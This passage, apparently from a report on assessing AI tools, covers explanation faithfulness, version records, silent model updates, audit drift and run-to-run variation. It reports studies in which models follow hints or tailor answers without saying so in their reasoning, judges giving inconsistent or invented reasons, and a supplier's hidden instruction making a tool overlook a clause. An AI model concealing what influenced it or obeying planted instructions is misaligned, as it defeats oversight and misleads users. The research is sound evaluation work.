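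An assessment tool gets much of its information from files, and models seem less likely to disclose how information from that source influences them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models clues about a person's preferences, such as their political leaning, and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 stated it less often when the clue arrived through a software tool, such as in a retrieved email, than when it was in the user's message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between software tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. The study didn't use contracts, but an email in the deal folder saying that the client is keen to sign might similarly influence a contract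 tool's answer without the reasoning stating it.

A model's written reasoning seems to be a better guide to how it reached a finding when the finding requires calculation. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them followed simple hints more often than chance would predict, frequently without mentioning them. For GPT-5.5, the rate of unmentioned following was 38 percentage points above the rate at which it chose the same answers with no hint. When the model had to do a calculation to decode the hint, unmentioned following fell close to that baseline for most models. The likely reason is that a model has to write out a hard calculation to complete it, although the researchers note that some models may have ignored hints they couldn't decode.

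These experiments look for things a model leaves out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model judged a case, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers' measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

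> gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of the 20 percentage points it could have risen. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, so they seem to contain some self-knowledge.

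However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In a traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it would let the car continue because it preferred not to intervene, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. An average gain is useful to a provider improving its tool, but a lawyer with one flagged contract can't tell whether the explanation is misleading and should treat it as a lead to check.

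Most of this evidence comes from exam questions and simple classifications rather than assessment tools. *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) describes a test for models that grade other models' writing. The test keeps the content the same, changes irrelevant cues such as length and confident tone, and checks whether the grades and explanations follow the cues. An operator could run the same test on its own grader.

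### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a table of points, instead of trying to explain complex ones. If a simple explanation matched a complex model in every case, nobody would need the complex model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which ones.

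Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate when the data comes as a table of meaningful features, though people often assume it must be. In one of Rudin's examples, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica audited. Rudin also criticised that audit for relying on a simplified model of COMPAS. That model depended on race, but this doesn't show that COMPAS itself did.

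The argument applies only partly to text, because a short list of rules can work on a table but can't interpret a contract. A provider can still make part of the tool readable. For example, a language model could find the liability clause and extract the cap, and a plain rule could then flag every contract that has no cap. The lawyer would only have to check the model's extraction.

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) objects that medicine relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and London thinks careful testing matters more than explanation. That is reasonable where somebody has done the testing, but the six large UK audit firms hadn't measured how their tools affected the quality of real audits. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) also found a drawback to readable models. People who could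 see a simple model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had more to take in.

How much it matters that an explanation is approximate depends on whether someone can check the finding against other evidence. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) accepts that approximate explanations can be enough, and this seems right in the ledger example, because the auditor goes on to check the invoice. Rudin's argument is strongest for something like a credit score, where the data is a table and the person affected has no such document to check.

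### The right to an explanation in EU law

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The information it gave her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

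The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the firm to disclose its formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores, so that she could check the result. The Court held that the firm had to explain the calculation however complex it was, but that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

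The Court suggested that, for this kind of scoring, it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the words "actually applied" imply that it has to be faithful. Shapley contributions alone might not satisfy the Court, since they don't show what change would have got her the phone contract.

The firm also can't withhold information just by invoking trade secrecy. It has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much she may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

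The judgment covers automated decisions about people, so it gives a supplier no right to know why a tool flagged its contract. It does apply to some assessment tools, because the same court held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If Dun & Bradstreet now told CK that a longer stay at the same address would have changed her score, she still couldn't rerun the model to check. The data protection authority could check more than she could, because the GDPR lets it demand the information it needs to investigate.

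## What a version is, and what happens to findings when it changes

An authority that could rerun CK's credit score would still learn little about the refusal if Dun & Bradstreet had changed its model since. Any test that alters the input and reruns the tool can explain an old finding only if the tool hasn't changed since producing it. Knowing the model's name isn't enough to establish that, because a finding depends on much more than the model.

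A *version record* lists everything that determined the output, and the operator stores one with each finding. The record for the flag on the packaging agreement might look like this.

| Part | How a change could alter the finding | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A retrained model reads clause 14 differently | Dated model name requested; same name returned |
| Serving software and hardware | Rougher arithmetic shifts a borderline score | Provider's own service, EU region; precision not disclosed |
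| System prompt | A reworded instruction narrows what counts as liability | Prompt 9: full text and hash |
| Retrieved documents | The clause library gains a new example of an acceptable term | Library of 2 November 2026; the three passages retrieved |
| Connected tools | A new PDF reader drops the schedules | PDF reader 3.2; extracted text saved |
| Settings | The model reasons for less time | Temperature 0; medium reasoning effort |
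| Threshold | A move from 60 to 75 removes the flag | Flag at 60 or above; this contract scored 71 |
| Case and output | A later draft of the contract replaces this one | Hash of the contract file; full response; 12 November 2026, 14:06 |

The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and the system prompt is the standing instructions the model receives with every contract. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if even one character in the file changes. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is.

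A *version* is one combination of the first seven rows. If the operator raises the threshold to 75, the tool is a new version, even though the model is the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that current rules for AI mostly concern the weights, while many changes after release happen in the prompts, filters, document search and tools around them. Those changes can matter a lot. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three occasions in 2025 when the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

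The operator can usually fill in its own part of the record exactly, but for the weights and how the model is served, it can only record what the provider discloses, which is often very little. Hosting companies can run a model at lower numerical precision to save money, which can change its answers. Of the seven that Abraham and Bucknall checked, only Together AI published the precision it used for each model.

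### Naming, rerunning and reconstructing

An operator that keeps good records can name the version that produced a finding, but it may not be able to rerun that version. Once the provider has retired the model, the operator can only reconstruct the finding from what it stored.

A model's name often doesn't identify its version, because many names are aliases that the provider points at newer models over time. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. An operator that logged only this name has no record of which release it used. All nine model providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey also offered dated or numbered names, but only two published a central list of which dated model each alias currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in its published safety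 tests. The survey relied on public documents and ordinary access, so it doesn't show that any provider served the wrong model.

To reproduce a finding, the operator needs the provider to keep the same model in service. Setting the temperature to zero reduces random variation, but the provider can still change the model. Replicate, which hosts models, came closest to guaranteeing the same model. It identifies each deployed version by a hash and keeps older versions available, so a tester who recorded the hash can later confirm that the version is identical.

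Suppose the purchase of the business goes badly and the company sues its law firm in 2028, long after the model has been retired. From the record, the firm could show the text the tool was given, the passages it retrieved, the score of 71 and the clause it cited. But the firm couldn't find out whether a £1 million cap would have removed the flag, because it would need to run the model again. Anyone who might need such answers has to run the tests before the model is retired.

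The record also has to contain the actual prompt and documents, because a link or an ID can stop working. OpenAI used to let customers keep reusable prompts on its servers. It then listed the feature for retirement on 30 November 2026 and advised customers to move the prompts into their own code. An operator that missed the notice and had logged only a prompt's ID might no longer know what instructions its tool had followed.

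Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, including retired ones. This might let it rerun an old finding if a court asked, but customers can't use a stored model unless Anthropic runs it for them. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model is shut down, presumably at a price large customers can afford more easily than small ones.

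### Silent changes and version changes

A *version change* is a move from one identified version of a tool or model to another. A *silent change* alters what the tool returns while its name stays the same.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, reported the first widely noted case of results changing between versions of a model. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between the two versions, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

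GPT-4's accuracy fell largely because the June version usually gave an answer without the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt called for. The March version had written out its reasoning, and the average response shrank from 638 characters to about 4 between the two versions. The June version also labelled almost every number composite, and because half the numbers were composite, it was right about half the time.

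Chen and colleagues compared two labelled versions, so a careful user could have known which one had answered. Users have no such label to check when a provider changes a model silently. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gives examples of changes a provider can make, such as retraining a model in service, compressing it or changing its system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services hourly for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes using a statistical test. They found none among OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 of the changes affected models whose weights anyone can download.

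These remain suspicions, because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

A change can be silent even if it is announced. On 8 October 2026, Google reported in its changelog that it now automatically routed requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update more narrowly, as an undisclosed change, so this one wouldn't count. But a relying party who sees "Gemini 3.7 Flash" in a report, and doesn't read Google's changelog, knows no more than if Google hadn't disclosed the change. The six large UK audit firms would have a similar difficulty, since they mostly relied on a tool's owner to notice changes.

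### A fairness audit repeated after a year

In New York City, a bias audit of a hiring tool counts as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined whether that is too long when a tool can change without notice. Facchini audited language models in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 calls over 13 months.

The models played a venture capitalist. Each was given a short start-up pitch with the founder's name and university, and had to decide whether to invest and how many euros. Only the name and university changed between pitches. The 36 names each signalled a gender and one of six origins. Three of the six universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each combination of name and university made one founder, for a total of 216, and each model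 judged every founder 25 times, or 5,400 calls per run.

Facchini concentrated on the extra money that founders from elite universities received. This effect was large and common to all the models, which makes a change easier to detect. (Facchini doesn't claim that it is unfair, since an investor may have reasons to value the degree.)

By the second audit, most of the original models were out of reach.

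| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The host, Together AI, withdrew it from the service that Facchini had used on 14 May 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | Still available under its 2025 name; OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 |

For GPT-4.1, Facchini compared nine effects across the two years: those of an elite university, the founder's gender, five origins and two university countries. A joint test of all nine gave p = 0.005, meaning that differences this large would arise about once in 200 times if nothing had changed. The elite university effect fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. In Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the amounts vary), it fell from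 0.47 to 0.37. The advantage of French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero.

There is fairly good evidence that GPT-4.1's answers changed, but much less evidence about which effects changed. Facchini's strictest test treats the 36 names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the independent observations and corrects for testing nine effects at once. No effect passed this test, and the fall in the elite effect had a corrected p of 0.585.

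In a repeat in October 2026, five weeks after the second audit, the elite effect was 0.38, almost the same as in September. This suggests that the fall over the year was more than ordinary variation. But the effects for gender and Latinx names changed about as much in those five weeks as they had over the whole year, and one repeat is too few to measure ordinary variation properly.

The first audit's records are also incomplete, because Facchini's software didn't log which model the provider said had answered in 2025. Billing records support the identity of three of the four models, but none survive for GPT-4.1, so the only evidence of its identity is the code that sent the requests. Facchini did keep the exact prompt files, and those from 2025 and 2026 are identical, so a changed prompt can't be the cause.

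Logging the returned name would have closed that gap, but the same name doesn't guarantee the same results. Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same name in September and October 2026, but its elite effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that did pass the strict test. Facchini can't tell whether this was a real change or noise, again because there was only one repeat.

### Facchini's theory of when evidence expires

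Facchini distinguishes two ways a model can change while its name stays the same. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the model but serves it differently, for instance with new infrastructure or a new safety filter. Anthropic did this openly in July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new filter and unchanged weights. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-4.1's answers alone don't show which kind of drift occurred, and Facchini offers version drift only as an interpretation.

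Providers usually publish the dates when they replace or retire a model, but rarely the dates of changes to how they run it. OpenAI does say in general terms that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

In Facchini's theory, how long an audit stays useful depends on who controls changes to the model and on whether the audited property belongs to one model or to a whole class. The elite effect seems to belong to the class, because it was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers, though its size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. A 2025 audit's finding that the models favour elite founders would still hold, but its figures would describe models that have since changed or disappeared.

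The successor to DeepSeek-V3.1 shows why the figures matter. Among founders who got funding, the elite advantage shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, which looks like progress. But the gap in the share of founders who got any funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Someone who repeated only the first measurement would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone. (The two models were audited a year apart, so time and the change of model are mixed up here.)

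The theory has had only limited testing. Facchini developed it after collecting the first two rounds of data, as the paper acknowledges, and the studies cover only properties of a class in models that a provider controls. I expect a contract tool's recall to be mostly a property of the particular version, since it depends on the prompt, the PDF reader and the threshold as well as the model. The 80% measured last spring would then stop applying when the version changed, even if findings about language models in general still held.

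### Notice periods and remedies

Facchini also read the public documents of the five model providers and Together AI. In their contracts, none of the companies promised to keep a particular model stable, and all reserved the right to change or discontinue the service. Notice periods appear in documentation that the provider can edit at any time. OpenAI and Mistral state a minimum of six months for their main models, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 60 days. Together AI gives two to three weeks, and Google states no minimum for stable models. None of these policies guarantees enough notice to cover a year-long audit certificate.

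Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice in only two cases. Mistral and, for GPT-4.1, OpenAI each gave three months instead of six. OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons but didn't say that either applied. However, OpenAI's own list shows that it gave the full six months for GPT-5 and o3. An operator can probably treat the stated period as a reasonable guide, but shouldn't set a deadline that depends on it.

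Facchini's main remedy is to repeat an audit when the model changes instead of at fixed intervals. A retirement notice or a redirect would trigger a new audit, and providers would have to announce such events. Each response would include the model name requested, the name of the model that answered and a fingerprint of the system that served it. Operators would also keep their prompts and scoring rules so they could tell a change in the test from a change in the model. Facchini also suggests auditing a property across a provider's successive models. This would suit a question like whether they favour elite founders, but it can't supply a current error rate.

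OpenAI already includes a shutdown date in the model list that software can query, so a tool could automatically warn its operator of the date. But operators depend on the provider for a fingerprint, and a small operator has little power to demand one.

### The same papers under two model versions

A study of AI peer review shows how much findings can change after an ordinary upgrade. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The conference hadn't yet decided which papers to accept, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. Each model filled in the official review form and rated papers from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as an acceptance.

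Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers. Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 10% of the same papers. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% of 60 papers, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15% of the same 60. Neither newer model accepted any paper that the older one had rejected.

When Guo reran an unchanged version, between 0 and 5 papers switched sides. Five is not negligible in a sample of 24, but these were borderline papers, and two moved up while three moved down. The new versions, by contrast, were consistently stricter.

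Rewording the prompt didn't fix this. Guo told both Opus versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions and asked them to rate accordingly. On the 24-paper sample, the older version then accepted 92% and the newer one 12%.

Part of the gap came from what the models wrote about the papers. Guo removed the scores from each version's critiques and had both versions rate both sets. The newer critiques alone lowered the acceptance share by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. After the critiques were rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked these weaknesses against 30 of the papers and found over 80% of them supported for both versions. If that model is right, the additional weaknesses seem to be mostly real. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in about 30% of their ratings on the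 smaller samples, which is far from either version's share on the 24 papers.

The two Opus versions agreed more on the order of the papers than on which to accept. Their rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order, but the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Two runs of the same version had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94. When each version accepted its own top 30%, the two agreed on about 46 of 56 papers. With their ordinary ratings, they agreed on 32, no better than chance.

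This suggests resetting the threshold for each version to keep the flagged share fixed, but a contract tool that always flagged the top 13.5% would flag 135 contracts in any pile of 1,000, even if nothing was wrong with any of them. Guo recommends fixing and reporting the version, and validating any threshold against human decisions whenever the version changes. In the study, five of the 11 steps between consecutive generations changed the acceptance share by no more than 12 points, but nobody could have known in advance which five.

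An upgrade can look like an improvement to the operator of a contract tool when it isn't one. Suppose the old version flags 135 of the 1,000 contracts, 40 of them bad, and the new version flags 60 at the same threshold, 25 of them bad. Precision rises from 30% to 42%, and the lawyers have less than half as many flags to check. Recall falls from 80% to 50%, but the operator doesn't see this because nobody opens the unflagged contracts, which now include 15 more bad ones.

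### Fixing a version or taking updates

An operator that keeps the same version, by requesting a dated model and changing nothing else it controls, can compare this month's findings with last month's. But it also keeps the version's faults. The contract tool, for example, will still miss terms in schedules, though its operator at least knows this and can have a lawyer read the schedules. An update might fix that weakness but introduce another that nobody has found yet.

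Known faults are more dangerous when someone can exploit them. If a supplier discovers a hidden instruction that makes the tool overlook a clause, the trick will keep working for as long as the operator uses the same version. This is a good reason not to stay on an old version for years.

An operator also cannot stay on one version indefinitely. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number, so it has to retire old ones to make room for new ones. An operator can avoid forced retirement by running an open-weight model on its own computers. It then decides when anything changes, but has to maintain and secure the system itself. Using an open-weight model through a hosting company gives much less control, as the 34 suspected changes to such models show.

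It is probably sensible for most operators to keep one version throughout a job and update between jobs, after running both versions on the same cases. OpenAI also advises comparing outputs before a switch. Contracts that lawyers have already read in full are ideal for this, because the operator can reset the threshold and measure recall again without paying for a second reading. The operator has to do this while both models are available, so the deadline for a tool that uses GPT-4.1 is before 14 January 2027.

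Even if the two versions had equal error rates, they wouldn't be interchangeable, because each could catch 40 of the 50 bad contracts and miss a different ten. If the old version is shut down in the middle of a deal, the operator should therefore run all the contracts through the new version, including those already assessed, and have a lawyer read every contract on which the two versions disagree.

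## Stability: the same case, the same finding

Some of those disagreements would appear even if the operator ran the old version twice. A finding can change because runs vary by chance, because someone has changed the tool, or because the world has changed. For example, a court ruling could make a harmless clause dangerous, and an unchanged finding would then be wrong. The operator can't tell whether an upgrade caused a changed finding unless it knows how much findings vary by chance.

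*Repeatability* is how consistently the same version of a tool gives the same finding when run again on the same case. It is the easiest property to test, because the operator only has to run the same contracts twice and doesn't need to know which are bad.

### Why the same version gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the software usually picks at random among those with high scores. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the output should be the same every time. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, also makes those choices repeatable. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed doesn't prevent differences in the calculations that produce the scores.

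Those differences arise because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, rounding removes each 4 and the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model does billions of additions. When the top two tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digit can change which one the software picks, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

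The order of the additions depends partly on how many customers' requests the server is processing together, because the size of this batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. Whether the tool flags a borderline contract can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at the time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies variation in batch size as the main cause of differing outputs at temperature zero. The company sent an open-weight Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

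When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 texts came out the same. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Batching is only one cause of these differences. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines those that arise when a server reuses stored calculations, even if it handles one request at a time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also affect the answer, especially for models that reason at length, because a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

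Anthropic's *Glossary* says that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero, on its own service and through other cloud companies. Customers may not be able to choose zero on Claude Haiku 5.5, because Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the settings that can cause an error on that model.

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has more control. vLLM, a popular program for running such models, has a mode meant to make the output independent of the batch, although vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as a beta feature. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mode and a similar one in a rival program, SGLang, kept the models' token scores identical to the last digit when the batch and other server conditions changed. Three of the four configurations tested matched every time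 on a Llama model, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test on a Gemma model. A mismatch in the last digit often changes no words, so these results don't show how many findings would change.

Their own program, Vosti, produced matching output in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved that its design keeps the scores the same. It was faster than vLLM's special mode but slower than SGLang's, and slower than both programs' ordinary modes. Identical output is possible, but *LLM-42* (2026) found in January that it was still used mainly for debugging and verification. It also seems well suited to checking a pile of contracts overnight, when nobody is waiting for a reply.

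### Cohen's kappa

Suppose the operator runs the contract tool twice on 200 contracts.

| | Second run flags | Second run clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run flags | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First run clears | 10 | 160 | 170 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The runs agree on 180 of the 200 contracts, or 90%. But two runs that each flagged 15% of the contracts at random would also agree on most of them. They would both flag 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% and both clear 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, for a total agreement of 74.5%. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the runs achieved:

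> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa here hardly depends on how the 20 disagreements split between the runs. If the first run had flagged all 20 and the second none, kappa would be about 0.62.

The company buying the business might find it easier to use the share of one run's flags that are missing from the other. Each run flags 30 contracts, and 10 of those are not on the other run's list, so a third of the flags the company received would depend on which run the law firm happened to send.

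### How much AI judges vary

Most of the research on repeatability concerns language models that grade other models. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics questions and name a winner or call a tie. Yorke fixed the model version and set the temperature to zero, but 21.2% of the outcomes changed in an identical repeat run.

The overall score showed almost none of this. It stayed close across three runs, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 questions moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. A provider that reports only a steady total has not shown that its tool is repeatable, because a contract tool could flag 135 contracts every time without flagging the same 135.

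Some models change their verdicts between identical runs much more often than others. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four AI judges ten times each at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. All four ran on a single Google cloud platform, so part of the difference may come from how that platform serves each model. Whatever the cause, operators have to measure the stability of their own tools, and Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns.

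### Robustness and accuracy

A repeatable tool gives the same finding for exactly the same input. A *robust* tool also gives the same finding after a change that shouldn't matter, such as saving a contract as a PDF instead of a Word file, reordering the schedules or rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. To test robustness, the operator has to subtract the disagreement that occurs even when nothing is changed. Yorke compared the findings from several sets of instructions with those from the default set. From each comparison, Yorke subtracted the disagreement between reruns of the same set, averaged over the two sets.

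| Change to the judge's instructions | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that differ when rerun unchanged | Excess | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds that the task is coding assistance | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points | +0.5 |
| Puts accuracy ahead of helpfulness | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points | −0.5 |
| Asks for a verdict without reasoning | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points | −4.1 |

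More than a quarter of the outcomes changed when the judge was told to put accuracy first, but the reruns showed that about three quarters of that was due to chance. A judge given this instruction arguably should reach some different verdicts, so the order of the two answers is a clearer example of something that shouldn't matter. When Ayyagari swapped the answers, the overall winner stayed the same, though the two models in that test clearly differed in quality.

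The judge that gave no reasoning was by far the most repeatable of the three, but it also called a tie on 43.5% of the questions, compared with 18.5% under the default instructions. Its instructions also left out several other steps, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. Nobody had established the right verdicts, so the study can't show which judge was more accurate. But an operator that chose a setup for repeatability alone would have ended up with a judge that often declined to pick a winner.

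A tool that never flags anything is perfectly repeatable and robust, but it misses every bad contract. Repeatability and robustness are therefore not evidence of accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the tool's findings with the right answers.

### "The Stability Trap"

A tool can also repeat its finding while giving a different reason each time. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, studied this at Workday, which sells HR software. Four language models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees. The same four models then judged every text against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review had at most 200 words or whether its tone was constructive, and gave a reason for each answer. Each model judged each text 90 times at temperature zero.

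The yes-or-no answers hardly changed, with average agreement between 99.3% and 99.99%. To measure how consistent the reasons were, Shergadwala grouped those that were essentially the same and calculated the share of the 90 runs in the largest group.

| Question | Share of runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Does the review include a required phrase about growth? | 99% |
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 19% |
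| Does the career statement have a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |

The judges almost always agreed that a review was short enough, but they gave different word counts, such as 185 in one run and 192 in another. At most one of the counts for a review can be correct, so most of the recorded reasons must be false, though the verdict could still be right. Shergadwala argues that the judges invent evidence to support a verdict of "compliant". The experiment doesn't establish this, because a judge that made a rough estimate each time would produce the same pattern.

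The low figure for "action-oriented" is less worrying because a judge might quote "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next, and both could be good evidence. The measure is also strict, since it treats 155 and 156 words as different reasons. The study didn't check whether the verdicts were correct, and its models are all more than a year old. Shergadwala's main recommendation, which doesn't depend on the exact figures, is to use ordinary code for anything it can check, such as a word count, and keep the language model for questions like tone.

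In a contract tool, the equivalent of a changing word count would be a flag that cites clause 14 in one run and clause 22 in the next. The operator should compare both the flags and the clauses they cite between runs. If the clauses differ, a lawyer can read both to see whether the contract has two problems or the tool has cited the wrong clause.

The study also shows a problem with kappa. On one question, the judges agreed 99.8% of the time, but a version of kappa for more than two runs was only 0.52. Shergadwala calls this a statistical artefact that appears when nearly every answer is the same, and prefers Gwet's AC1, which was 0.996. For a tool that looks for rare faults, though, the low kappa can be informative. Suppose two runs on 1,000 contracts both clear 997, both flag one and disagree on two. Agreement is again 99.8%, but kappa is about 0.5 because the runs agree on only one of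 the three contracts that either of them flagged. Reporting the whole table of agreements and disagreements is safest, since anyone can calculate either statistic from it.

### Majority votes

An operator can reduce variation by running the tool several times and taking the majority finding, but this also makes the tool's usual mistakes more consistent. If the tool flags a particular bad contract in 70% of runs, a majority of five runs flags it about 84% of the time. If it flags the contract in half of its runs, the majority also flags it half the time. If it flags the contract in only 10% of runs, the majority flags it less than 1% of the time.

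The operator could instead flag a contract if any of the five runs flags it. If a single run has a 10% chance of catching a contract, this would raise the chance to 41%, but it would also cause more false alarms.

Five runs cost about five times as much as one, but an operator can often skip some of them. In a vote of three, the third run matters only if the first two disagree. For the 200 contracts above, the operator could do a third run on only the 20 where the first two disagreed, and get the same result with 420 runs instead of 600.

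Voting can't fix errors that the runs share. If the contract tool misses terms in schedules because it reads schedules badly, it will probably miss them in every run. Even different models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth only about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Repeated runs of one model presumably share even more errors.

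*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models answering legal questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. That comparison slightly favors the best model, because the weaker models had equal votes and an operator may not know in advance which model is best. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks.

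### When variation is useful

Variation isn't always a fault, because it can show that a case is borderline. In Yorke's study, rerunning the same comparison changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when another run had found the two answers equal, but only about 5% of the time when it had found a large difference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a clearer pattern in a judge that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. When the judge assessed one set of answers five times, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

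Tools can give different findings on the same case partly because many of them have to answer yes or no. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that AI judges often pick a winner even when their average scores for the answers differ little. A contract tool could instead report that it flagged an agreement in three of five runs, so that a lawyer could read that agreement first. An operator who keeps only the result of a majority vote loses this information.

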